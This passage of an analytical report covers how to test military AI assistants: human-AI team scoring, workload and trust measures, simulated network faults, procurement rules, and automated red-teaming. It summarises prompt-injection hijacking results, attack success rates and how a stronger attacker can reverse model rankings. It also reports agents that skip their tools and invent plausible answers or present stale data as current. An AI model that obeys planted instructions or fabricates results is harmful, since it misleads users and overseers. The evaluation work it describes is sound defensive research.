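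The comparison favoured the software in several ways. It set the best tool against typical human performance. The operators faced problems deliberately chosen from outside their normal training and used unclassified stand-ins for their usual data. Ohlund said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the company behind the best tool had put all the briefing material into a form its software could use. He also said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. The simulation did not include weather, so staff announced its effects.

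None of these accounts gives scores for people, AI and teams on the same tasks. DASH 3 shows that one tool's plans were valid far more often than people's, but not how often operators using that tool chose a valid plan. With the AI at 97 percent, a team could outscore it by at most 3 points on this measure. Harder problems would leave more room for people to improve on the AI's results.

The Air Force continued the series in 2026. In May, it linked tools for three steps of the planning process. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, a captain said the team now had time for five or six jobs in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken the week before, though the team had also had a week's practice. For an event in July, G2Xchange's *Call 02 DASH* (2026) lists a maximum award of about $36,000 per participant. The tools are therefore best understood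 as quick prototypes, and a product that a company has spent years developing could do better or worse.

The July event came closer to what DIU wants from a harness. Government software connected competing companies' tools and took real-time measurements of runs with and without them, according to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. The article gives no scores.

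### Workload and usability

DIU wants measures of workload and usability because a tool can improve results while exhausting its users, or make the work much easier without changing the results. The most common workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how poorly they think they performed.

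In the original version, people also compare the six items in pairs and say which contributed more to their workload. There are 15 pairs, and an item's weight is the number of times they pick it. The total is

workload = (sum of each rating × its weight) / 15.

Here is an invented set of answers from an analyst who has just finished a port case:

| Item | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 |
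| Time pressure | 70 | 4 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 |
| Frustration | 40 | 2 |
| Poor performance | 30 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |

The weighted score is 65. Many researchers skip the weights and take a simple average. Here that gives 48, because it counts the physical demand of a desk job as heavily as the mental demand. Either version works for comparing analysts with and without the assistant, but testers should not compare a weighted score with an unweighted one.

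A lower workload score is not always better, because an analyst who stops checking the assistant's work will report less effort and time pressure. Testers should consider workload together with the number of errors people catch. Self-reports also depend on memory and mood, so it helps to add a measure taken during the task, such as how quickly analysts respond to an unrelated message.

Testers often measure usability with the System Usability Scale, in which people rate how much they agree with ten statements, such as "I thought the system was easy to use." Their answers are converted to a score from 0 to 100. Watching a few analysts use the assistant is usually more helpful for fixing it, because a low score does not show what confused them.

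Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory collected data on workload and teamwork in DASH 2, but gives no figures. The laboratory's DASH lead later said that a well-designed team can free up an operator's "cognitive resources". Comparing workload scores from runs with and without the AI tools would show how much the tools reduce workload.

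### Over-trust and under-trust

People over-trust an AI system when they accept its wrong answers, and under-trust it when they reject its right ones. An average team score does not distinguish between the two. Suppose two analysts, Ruiz and Chen, each review 40 summaries, ten of which contain a serious error planted by testers. Ruiz accepts everything. Chen corrects all ten errors but spoils ten good summaries by changing them. Both end up with 30 good summaries.

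Ruiz and Chen both score 75 percent. Ruiz accepted all ten wrong summaries, so Ruiz needs practice checking sources. Chen rejected a third of the good ones and needs to learn where the assistant is reliable. If most analysts behaved like Ruiz, the office might also change the software, for example by showing the source beside each claim.

Planted errors should resemble the system's real ones, which testers can find in the logs of earlier runs. In the *Orsa* case, the altered summary might cite the website's copy of the newspaper story as independent confirmation. An absurd error would only show that people are paying minimal attention. Testers should keep the altered cases out of the main team score, because the AI did not make those mistakes when it worked alone.

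The number of planted errors is a compromise between realism and the length of the test. If the assistant makes a serious error in 3 percent of summaries, an analyst would have to review over 330 of them to meet ten. Planting errors in a quarter of the summaries makes the test much shorter, but analysts may notice and become more suspicious than they would be at work. Testers could instead use the realistic rate and pool the results. If 24 analysts reviewed 20 summaries each, they would meet about 14 errors in total, enough for a rough estimate for the office but not for any one analyst.

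An analyst who accepts a wrong answer from an AI might have made the same mistake alone. Testers can distinguish this from over-trust by asking for the analyst's own answer before showing the AI's, then counting how often the analyst changes it. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that people working with GPT-4o went from wrong to right on 29 percent of questions and from right to wrong on 8.6 percent. With the weaker Llama model, changes from right to wrong rose to 12.3 percent. But asking for an answer first takes time and may make people think harder than they normally would.

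In the experiment with fixed advice, Riedl and Weidmann found that people differed nearly as much in how readily they followed the AI as in their own judgment. A person who follows almost all of the AI's advice will do well with an accurate system and badly with a poor one. A team score therefore applies only to the system tested, and an update that changes the system's error rate could change the score.

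Asking people how much they trust a system is a weak substitute for these measures. The Air Force reported that operators' trust rose steadily during DASH 3. That is a good sign only if they still rejected the bad plans, which its account does not cover.

### Few experts, learning effects and short-lived models

This experiment takes even more of the experts' time than a human baseline. At 45 minutes per case, 24 analysts doing 40 port cases each would need 720 hours. A smaller study may be too imprecise to be useful. If 12 analysts worked alone, another 12 used the assistant, and scores typically varied by 12 points between people, the difference between the two groups' average scores would have a standard error of about 5 points, nearly as large as the 6-point gain from the assistant in the illustration.

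Having every analyst work both with and without the assistant gives a more precise result, much as pairing tasks does in a comparison of two systems. If the assistant's benefit had a standard deviation of 8 points across analysts, testing 24 of them would give a standard error of about 1.6 points. The drawback is that people learn during the test. An analyst who sees the assistant compare ship photographs may start doing so without it, which would make the tool look less useful. Evaluators can detect this learning by varying which condition comes first, and reduce it with a few practice cases at the start.

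The office also wants to know about learning, since its analysts would use the assistant for months. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most had neglected ways to help people learn, such as telling them whether their answers were right. Studies that gave such feedback showed somewhat better team results, though the evidence was tentative. A test that lasts one afternoon may therefore underestimate how well a trained team would perform. Reporting early and late sessions separately would show whether people improve.

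Models change faster than researchers can finish these studies. In November 2026, Riedl and Weidmann published a study of two models from 2024. By the time an agency finished a similar year-long experiment, the supplier might no longer offer the model tested.

The office can save some work by reusing the analysts' scores without AI, which will probably not change much in a year. The harness can test a new model without analysts overnight. Only the team sessions need people again, and the office could start those with a small sample of cases. If the new model alone scored 88 instead of 80, the old team score of 76 would be out of date, but the office would know that a new team had to beat 88. The comparison would be weaker than one from a fresh experiment, because the analysts in the new sessions might differ from those who set the human score.

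### When a person has to decide

Sometimes the AI alone scores best, but law or policy requires a person to make the decision. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, for example, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, though this need not mean that a person approves each strike. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that measuring how much the AI helps the human is useful where full automation is ruled out.

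In the port illustration, the office would then choose between 70 for analysts alone and 76 for analysts with the assistant. Buying the assistant makes sense, even though the team fails DIU's test. The −4 is still worth reporting because it shows how much accuracy is lost in the current way of working. The office might recover some of that accuracy by having the assistant find the reports and extract the dates while the analyst reconciles conflicts and sets the confidence level.

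An average score can also hide whether the person catches serious errors, which is the reason for requiring a person. A team that scores 76 might make more small mistakes than the AI alone but catch the one error that would send a patrol after the wrong ship. Evaluators can test for this by planting such errors and checking whether the reviewer catches them. If reviewers with ten seconds per plan approve nearly every bad one, their approval may satisfy the rule requiring human review without making the decision any safer.

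## Testing under failing networks and deliberate attack

An AI system that works well at headquarters may fail on a ship with a weak satellite link, or after an enemy has planted a document in its files. DIU wants the harness to simulate "operational stress and network degradation" (quoted in DefenseScoop) and to run automated attacks. For both tests, evaluators run a set of tasks under normal conditions, repeat them with a controlled disturbance, and measure how much worse the system does.

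### Giving every system the same outage

The harness can create the disturbance with a proxy, a program that sits between the AI system and the services it uses. The proxy passes on requests and replies, but can also delay a reply, cut it short, drop it or return an error. If the system relies on a hosted model, testers need one proxy on the link to the model and another on the links to databases and other tools, because either set of links can fail while the other still works.

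Testers can take the timing of the faults from a recording of a real link, such as a ship's connection during an exercise, or from a random schedule that the harness can recreate from its seed. Recordings are more realistic, but testers can generate as many random schedules as they want, so a supplier can't tune its product to one of them.

Two systems tested on the same fault schedule may encounter different faults. Suppose the link fails two minutes into a port case. A system that finishes in 90 seconds is unaffected, while a slower one loses its search. This difference is fair if speed would also help in the field. The schedule could instead break every third call, but then a system that makes fewer calls encounters fewer faults. Scheduling faults by the clock suits DDIL tests better, since a real outage doesn't depend on how many calls a system has made.

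*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes using the same set of random seeds for every system so that researchers can pair the results. But the method under test is also one of the inputs used to generate each fault, so each system could face different faults at the same average rate. A procurement harness should generate faults without using the system's name.

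*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents an open-source tool for isolating the effect of a single fault. It records every reply from an agent's tools during a normal run, then repeats the run and replays those replies with one altered, so testers can trace a change in behaviour to that fault. If the agent then requests something that isn't in the recording, the request goes to the live service. A military harness could send it to a replica instead.

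### Why retries help less than expected

Suppose an assistant needs five remote calls to finish a task and each succeeds 90 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all five succeed with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. With one retry per call, a call fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 1 percent of the time. All five then succeed with probability 0.99⁵, or 95 percent.

Real failures are not independent. A call that fails because of jamming will probably fail again a second later. Testers can imitate this with a link that has two states. Each second, a working link fails with probability a and a failed link recovers with probability b, so

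share of time down = a / (a + b), and average outage = 1/b seconds.

With a = 1/540 and b = 1/60, the link is still down 10 percent of the time, but outages last a minute on average. If the assistant makes its five calls a second apart, all five succeed 89.3 percent of the time. Retrying each failed call after one second raises this only to 89.5 percent.

These figures are higher than 59 percent because the failures cluster together and leave most tasks unaffected. But the retry that was expected to give 95 percent now barely helps, and during an outage nearly every task on the network fails at once. An enemy is most likely to jam a link during an attack, so the failures may come when the unit most needs the assistant. If the user can wait two minutes before retrying, the retry would work about 80 percent of the time. A test that spreads faults at random would overrate systems that simply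 retry.

### Hosted, local and switching systems

A supplier could offer a large hosted model, a small model that runs on the unit's own computer, or software that uses the hosted model but switches to the local one when it can't reach the hosted one. The table gives invented results for a port assistant on a ship that already holds copies of the reports. Without those copies, a local model would be little use when the link fails.

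| Invented result | Hosted | Small local | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, good link | 84% | 68% | 84% |
| Correct, unstable link | 55% | 68% | 74% |
| Correct, no link | 0% | 68% | 68% |
| Wrong without a warning, no link | 0% | 24% | 24% |
| Typical delay, no link | No answer | 40 seconds | 70 seconds |

If the link were always either good or down, it would have to be up 81 percent of the time for the hosted model to match the local one. The switching system does at least as well as both, but it waits 30 seconds before switching to the local model. With a shorter wait, it would discard hosted answers that were only slow. Users would also get summaries of two different qualities, so each summary should be labeled with the model that wrote it. Testers should try links that drop and return in the middle of a task, when a system might lose its notes or start again.

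Without a network link, the hosted system gives no answers and therefore makes no mistakes. An office that prefers no summary to a wrong one might choose it over a local model whose summaries are misleading a quarter of the time.

### What to measure besides accuracy

The report should give the share of tasks finished before the deadline, because an average delay can hide slow cases. If most summaries take a minute but one in ten takes half an hour, an analyst preparing a briefing needs to know about the slow ones.

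A system should also fail safely. Suppose an assistant orders a fuel seal, and the order arrives but the confirmation is lost. If the assistant tries again, the depot gets two seals. That is a minor problem, but duplicating a request for an air strike would be much worse. The assistant's final answer may look fine whether or not it duplicated the order, so testers need to check what the system changed in the replica database.

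A third measure is whether the system tells the user that information is missing. In the *Orsa* case, a good assistant that couldn't reach the harbour log would say so and lower its confidence. Mazumder and Lia require this in many of their tests. For example, an agent that encounters a timeout passes only if it acknowledges the problem and doesn't invent an answer.

Five agent configurations each attempted 120 scenarios. The best passed 105 and the weakest 77. Most coped well with visible errors but did much worse when a tool returned a normal-looking result that was out of date, contradictory, irrelevant or empty. The best agent passed 29 of 40 such scenarios, and the weakest passed 13. In one, the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure, labelled with its year. Three of the five agents presented it as current.

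An assistant could make the same mistake with a ship's copy of an archive that had not updated for two days. An empty search would mean that the copy had no recent data, but the assistant might report that there were no ships. Retries do little for this kind of fault. They raised the weakest agent's success rate after timeouts and errors from as low as 30 percent to 100 percent, but the agent still handled only three or four of the ten stale-data scenarios correctly. Mazumder and Lia wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves and treat these findings as a hypothesis.

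An LLM judge may be able to mark this behaviour. The judge in *AgentCheck* agreed with two human markers on whether an agent had communicated its uncertainty, with kappas of 0.69 and 0.73, slightly higher than the agreement between the two humans.

### How much faults cost current agents

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They tested two open models in three scaffolds on 25 tasks, with and without faults, and based the mix of faults on 57,240 discussions of bugs and code changes from public MCP projects.

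The average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Agents still finished 88 to 97 percent of tasks, depending on the model and scaffold, so a test that counted only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the decline. Gpt-oss-120B kept no greater share of its score than the 20B version. The scaffold seemed to matter more than model size, though the evidence is only suggestive.

In 17 of the 450 runs set up with faults, an agent avoided them by giving a plausible answer without calling any tools. Leaving out all 55 runs in which the agent encountered no fault increases the loss from 60 to 67 percent. A port assistant that made up its summaries would also be unaffected by network failure, so scorers need to check that its answers are based on the reports.

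The experiment is only a partial guide to DDIL conditions. Both models ran locally, so their own connections never failed. Bug reports mostly describe software that stays broken until someone fixes it, and 91 percent of the faults in the mix were permanent. Delays and lost replies, the faults most like those on a bad radio link, made up less than 10 percent. A DDIL test would need many more of them, in bursts.

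*ReliabilityBench* (2026) tests timeouts, rate limits and partial replies both separately and together, and it rewords the tasks at the same time. Soldiers under stress will probably type shorter, less careful requests, so a harness that varied only the network would miss part of what DIU calls operational stress.

### Automated attacks

In automated red-teaming, software does much of the attacker's work. One program writes an attack, the harness delivers it, and a checker determines whether the system did something forbidden. The attacking program may then use the result to improve its next attempt. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed.

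The main concern for agents that read outside material is hijacking, which CAISI also tested in its DeepSeek comparison. An agent usually receives its developer's instructions and the documents it reads as one combined input. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* attributes the weakness to this lack of separation, which means the agent may treat text in a document as a command.

Some of the best evidence on deliberate attacks comes from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final answer, so an analyst who read only that answer would not know that anything had happened.

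Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. The rules helped the attackers, who could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The rates also depend on which models and scenarios people chose to attack, so they are more useful for roughly comparing models than for predicting real breaches.

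CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that more capable models were not consistently more secure. An agency therefore can't assume a model is secure because it scores well on the port benchmark.

The hijacking test should also include the agent's normal work, because an agent that ignored every document would resist all attacks hidden in documents but be useless. Testers can run each case with and without the attack and report both the attack success rate and the quality of the summaries.

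### Why the number of tries matters

If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, then

chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

An attacker who can send a thousand emails needs only one to work. If each try independently has a 2 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 18 percent in 10 tries and 87 percent in 100. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that attacks hidden in content succeeded 3.77 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests. At that rate, 18 independent tries would give an attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once.

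Tries are usually not independent, because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7 percent for one try, 33.6 percent for ten and 63 percent for 100. The formula predicts 38 percent for ten and 99 percent for 100. Testers should therefore measure the success rate at several numbers of tries instead of calculating it from the rate for one.

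Older results show that the risk can rise quickly with repeated queries. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) drew on about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models. On a selected set of attacks, one query made models break the rules in 20 to 60 percent of the behaviours tested, and with ten queries the rate for most models approached 100 percent.

The average also combines harmless and serious attacks. In CAISI's experiment with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, five kinds of hijacking succeeded 57 percent of the time on average, and 80 percent after 25 tries. One kind made the agent send an innocuous email and another made it run a malicious program, so a commander would want a separate success rate for each.

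### A stronger attacker can reverse the ranking

A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful as suppliers train their models to resist it. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for that version of Claude, the success rate rose to 81 percent, from 11 percent for the best older attack. They tested the new attacks on different tasks from the ones used to develop them, so the attacks had not just exploited quirks of the test cases.

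In a more recent example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the model failed only 1 percent of the time on a fixed set of attacks from Gray Swan when the attacker had 15 tries. Anthropic also let an automated attacker make 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, then repeated the test with a version that had trained for longer.

| Model | First attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with extra safeguard | Scenarios broken despite safeguard |
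|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the first attacker, but less safe against the stronger one. The extra safeguard, which looks for planted instructions in tool results, blocked most attempts but failed at least once in nearly every scenario. Both attackers had trained on the same 40 scenarios, so their success rates are probably much higher than an outsider could achieve, though still useful for finding weaknesses.

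The Fable 5.1 figure also depends on another model. When a safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus 4.8 answered about 64 percent of the requests in the stronger test, including those behind every successful attack. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijacking. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the rest, because the filter may have diverted the most dangerous ones. A classified installation with a different filter or fallback model could score very differently.

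The same problem could arise in a system that switches to a small local model when its link fails. If the small model is easier to hijack, an enemy could jam the link and then attack the small model. Testing outages and attacks separately would miss this. *AgentCheck*, for example, injects only one fault at a time. A harness should attack each model in a switching system and repeat some of the attacks while the link is down.

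Comparing vendors fairly is also harder with attacks than with ordinary tasks. Anthropic warns that models tend to do worse against attacks that contestants developed by practising on them, and it leaves such models out of its comparison. Attacks also transfer unevenly between models. In Dziemian and colleagues' reruns, attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on other models 44 to 81 percent of the time, while none that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A test set built from attacks on one weak model could therefore make all the stronger ones look safe.

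Each bidder's system should therefore face two tests. The first would use a shared set of attacks drawn from many models. The second would give the same attacking software an equal number of attempts to adapt to each system. This is closer to what a determined enemy would do, but the software may still be better at attacking the kinds of model its developers know.

### What a clean result leaves open

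If a system resists all of 300 independent attacks, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as 3/300, or 1 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level (by the statistical "rule of three"). At that rate, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. This limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, and a real attacker may use other kinds. An agency should plan for some attacks to succeed, for example by restricting which files an agent can open and requiring approval before it sends anything.

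New attacks keep the test useful for longer. Gray Swan regularly holds new competitions, and the government could do the same for classified systems, using cleared staff. Sharing successful attacks with suppliers helps them fix their products, but the next test then needs new attacks. Testers can withhold some attacks to check whether a fix also stops attacks the supplier hasn't seen.

Public research offers little evidence about attacks on AI in combat. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a DARPA notice posted on governmentcontracts.us, describes a program to build a military AI red team. It says that nobody has demonstrated theoretical attacks on AI in operational settings and concludes that the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". The planned team would test ground and air vehicles that the military could deploy within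 one to three years.

Simulated networks have a similar weakness. A recorded outage unfolds the same way whatever the unit does, but an enemy can watch for a backup link and jam it too. Operators may also switch off a slow assistant or stop reading its warnings. Testers could record what happens to links and users during field exercises, replay those conditions in the harness, and check whether the systems that did well in simulation also did well in the field.

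## From test results to buying and deploying AI

A test result is useful to the military only if a different result would lead someone to act differently. A score on the port benchmark could determine which company gets a contract, whether analysts receive an update, or whether they may use the assistant for urgent warnings as well as routine summaries. If the office has already promised to install every new version, it will do so whether the score is 60 or 85 percent.

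Press accounts of MYSTIC DEPOT mention no passing score and no rule that a system must pass before an agency buys it. The effect of its scores would therefore depend on broader rules for buying and deploying AI. Congress, the Pentagon and the White House have changed those rules since December 2025.

### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, according to a strategy memo he signed on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). CDAO has to arrange this with suppliers, and the memo makes it "a primary procurement criterion". A company that can deliver quickly to classified networks could therefore win a contract over one with a slightly better model.

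The memo also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements that do not come from a law. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", along with contracting, hiring and security approvals. No public document shows that a law requires a MYSTIC DEPOT test, so the board could presumably waive one.

Hegseth assigned Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, to set up the board. CDAO has also reported to him since August 2025, according to GAO's October 2026 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*. Michael therefore oversees both an office that writes guidance on testing AI and the board that can set tests aside. He should be able to settle disputes between them quickly, but he is also one of the officials pressing the department to move faster.

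CDAO ranks AI projects by speed and impact, and the memo bases future funding mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. Usage is a poor measure of quality, since analysts may like an assistant for its speed and never notice its mistakes. Effects on missions are a better measure and can reveal faults that a benchmark misses, but users then discover those faults during real work.

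### The objectivity benchmarks

Hegseth gave CDAO 90 days, until 9 April, to establish "benchmarks for model objectivity" as another primary criterion for buying models. The aim is to keep out models with ideological tuning that interferes with truthful answers. As of early December 2026, no such benchmarks are public, and no public source connects them with MYSTIC DEPOT. DIU's project could hardly have produced them in time, because bidding closed 16 days before the deadline.

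*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October that gives contracting staff three templates. One helps the buyer choose what a vendor must disclose, and the others supply wording for solicitations and contracts. The memo carries out a July 2025 executive order that requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The White House budget director had already sent all agencies instructions on the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025).

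A vendor's documents can describe how the developer trained the model, but an agency still has to test the model to see how it answers questions. The Pentagon guidance also notes that a reseller will usually have less information than the original developer.

In R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, a critic of the January memo asks what objectivity means when a model assesses an enemy's intentions or recommends which targets to attack first. People may not learn the right answer for years, if ever. But parts of the executive order are easier to test. For example, it requires models to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The port benchmark's marks for conflicts and confidence measure something close to this.

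Neutrality is harder to judge from test results. Testers can give a model two versions of a scenario that differ only in the country or political party involved, and count how often its advice changes. CSIS and Scale AI did something similar with countries in their foreign policy benchmark. Someone still has to decide whether a change in advice reflects bias or good judgment, because two countries with the same number of ships may have very different records of using them.

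### Fitting a test into 30 days

The table gives an invented timetable for testing a new model in the port assistant. It assumes that the harness, the benchmark and the analysts' earlier scores already exist, and that the supplier cooperates.

| Days | Step | Work for software | Work for people | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Connect the model and run 200 unclassified cases | Runs and scores the cases | Check the connector and settings | 8 |
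| 2–5 | Run attacks and simulated outages | Writes attacks, creates faults, scores results | Judge how serious the failures are | 20 |
| 4–12 | Install a copy on the classified network | Scans files and compares hashes | Agree terms, approve and transfer the copy | 40 |
| 13–15 | Run the secret cases | Runs them and compares both copies | None unless something breaks | 0 |
| 13–18 | Check the scoring | Picks samples and flags odd logs | Re-mark 100 answers and read 60 logs | 27 |
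| 16–23 | Test analysts with the assistant | Records answers and times | Twelve analysts do eight cases each | 72 |
| 24–27 | Decide how analysts may use it | Drafts the report | Weigh the results and set limits | 10 |
| 28–30 | Release it to the first users | Installs the update and starts monitoring | Brief the users | Not counted |

The total is 177 hours. Software could run all the cases in a few days, but the human work accounts for most of the elapsed time because the analysts have other work and someone has to check the LLM judge again on the new model's answers.

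Installation is the step most likely to overrun. Before software runs on a military network, an official normally has to confirm that its security risks are acceptable by issuing an authorisation to operate. In his memo, Hegseth asks offices to accept one another's authorisations more quickly. This would save time when a second office installs the same model, but the first office would still have to review it.

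The timetable leaves no time for a second attempt. If the testers discovered on day 18 that the assistant had started hiding disagreements between sources, the supplier would need to fix the fault and the testers would have to repeat several steps. The office would have to miss the deadline, release the model with restrictions, or release it with a known fault. A sensible restriction would be to let analysts use the new version to find reports but keep the old version for summaries.

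Some work takes longer than 30 days. The human baseline for 200 port cases would take 450 hours, and a comparison with field results needs months of real use. An office that starts without a benchmark or a baseline could still run general tests for hijacking and network failure, but it would learn little about whether the model can do the job.

The 30-day period starts when a model becomes public, so testers could gain time by starting earlier. The UK AI Security Institute already tests some models before release. If the Pentagon negotiated similar access, it could finish the unclassified steps by release day and use that period for the classified copy and the analysts. Testers would have to rerun a sample of cases on the final version, because suppliers often change a model shortly before release.

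### What the White House requires

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It covers the military, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with national security work. Its four "pillars" are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under assurance, agencies must ensure that their AI systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must test them to protect qualities such as security and availability.

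The memo defines all four words, and a harness could test part of each:

- **Reliability** is performing as required under given conditions. Repeated runs of the ordinary port cases would measure it.
- **Robustness** is keeping up performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones. Simulated outages and damaged reports would test this.
- **Steerability** is the ability to shape a system's behaviour towards chosen objectives. Testers could tell the assistant to disregard a source and check whether it does.
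- **Controllability** is the ability to monitor a system and correct it. Testers could stop an agent halfway through a task and see whether it stays stopped.

Agencies must also ensure that no company or enemy can disable a system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier's power to switch off its model depends on the contract and on who runs the servers, so a benchmark can't detect it. Rerunning the benchmark regularly could at least reveal unannounced changes.

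The table lists the tasks most relevant to testing. The National Security Agency (NSA), which appears several times, collects electronic intelligence and helps protect military and intelligence networks.

| Due in 2026 | Task | Responsible officials |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and White House budget director |
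| 3 September | Plan for computing facilities, including an AI test range | White House science adviser and budget director, with defence, energy and intelligence officials |
| 3 October | Faster purchasing of advanced models from several vendors | Secretary of War, Director of National Intelligence and heads of agencies with intelligence units |
| 3 October | Joint strategy for managing AI risk, with basic security practices | Secretary of War, Director of National Intelligence and NSA director |
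| 3 October | Standard TEVV methods | Secretary of War, through the NSA director, and Director of National Intelligence |

The last task overlaps most with MYSTIC DEPOT. DIU is part of Hegseth's department and ODNI is the intelligence director's office, so both sponsors belong to organisations that have to produce the standard methods. However, the memo does not mention the project, and it gives the department's share of the work to the NSA rather than to DIU or CDAO. A harness built to one set of rules could need expensive changes if the NSA's methods differed.

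Officials may have met the October deadline without the public seeing the result. Two White House officials review the methods, and the memo calls for publication only "where appropriate". The test range also depends on money from Congress.

*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* assesses the memo in two essays, one by Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the NSA, and one by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official. Nguyen reads the memo as requiring both speed and safeguards. Under President Biden, companies voluntarily submitted frontier models to NIST for testing. Nguyen argues that the new memo brings testing inside the national security agencies and makes assurance a condition of the contract. Horowitz thinks the memo continues more of Biden's policy than the White House admits, but he questions whether people will trust this administration to carry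 it out.

In *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring also expects the four pillars to become contract requirements. If that happens, a MYSTIC DEPOT score could serve as evidence that a supplier had met its contract. The national security memorandum gives outsiders no right to enforce it in court, so a losing bidder could not sue just because an agency had skipped its tests.

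### What Congress requires

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, includes an assessment requirement that the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), a team led by the head of CDAO must arrange assessments of the department's major AI systems by 2028 and brief Congress. The team closes by 2030. Its assessment framework must cover testing procedures, security and compliance with ethical principles, according to Lawfare.

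The 2028 deadline allows much more time than Hegseth's 30 days. A system that received a new model every quarter would use about eight models in two years. An assessment of one model would soon be out of date unless the department reran the tests on each new one, which DIU wants the harness to do.

Lawfare also describes two sections on the intelligence agencies. One requires each agency to track how effective, safe and lawful its AI systems are, among other qualities. The other calls for testing standards for common uses of AI, with the amount of testing based on risk. The military and the intelligence agencies could therefore end up with separate standards under the act, and another set under NSPM-11. One harness could still work for all these standards if it kept detailed records of each run, since an agency can score the same stored answers against more than one standard.

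The act also restricts which AI models the harness can use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, section 1532 bars the department from using AI from DeepSeek and certain other suppliers, including those in China. The secretary can grant case-by-case waivers for purposes such as evaluation. Chinese open models would otherwise be attractive as baselines, and the best downloadable judge in Norman and colleagues' study, Kimi K2.5, is Chinese. A contractor would need a waiver to use these models.

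A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would make companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more report problems after the department has bought their models, according to Vincent (2026), *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. They would have 72 hours to report incidents such as the theft of a model's weights, and seven days to report serious weaknesses or worrying behaviour. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

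The bill could improve testing but would not replace it. If a supplier reported that its agent had evaded a safeguard, testers could turn the incident into a new test case and run it on every other agent. The threshold would exempt many small companies, although some of them build their products on models from larger suppliers that the bill would cover.

The bill was still a proposal when Vincent described it on 8 October. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The House Armed Services Committee has drafted sections of the 2027 authorisation act that cover deploying AI models rapidly and reporting AI incidents.

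### Whether deployment is outrunning testing

In May 2025, before these requirements appeared, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, to shrink from 94 people to about 45, saying some of its work was redundant. DOT&E mainly oversees tests of major weapons and other large programs, so it would not check every chatbot update. But it sponsored the Virginia Tech harness, and it does not answer to the officials who run the programs it reviews.

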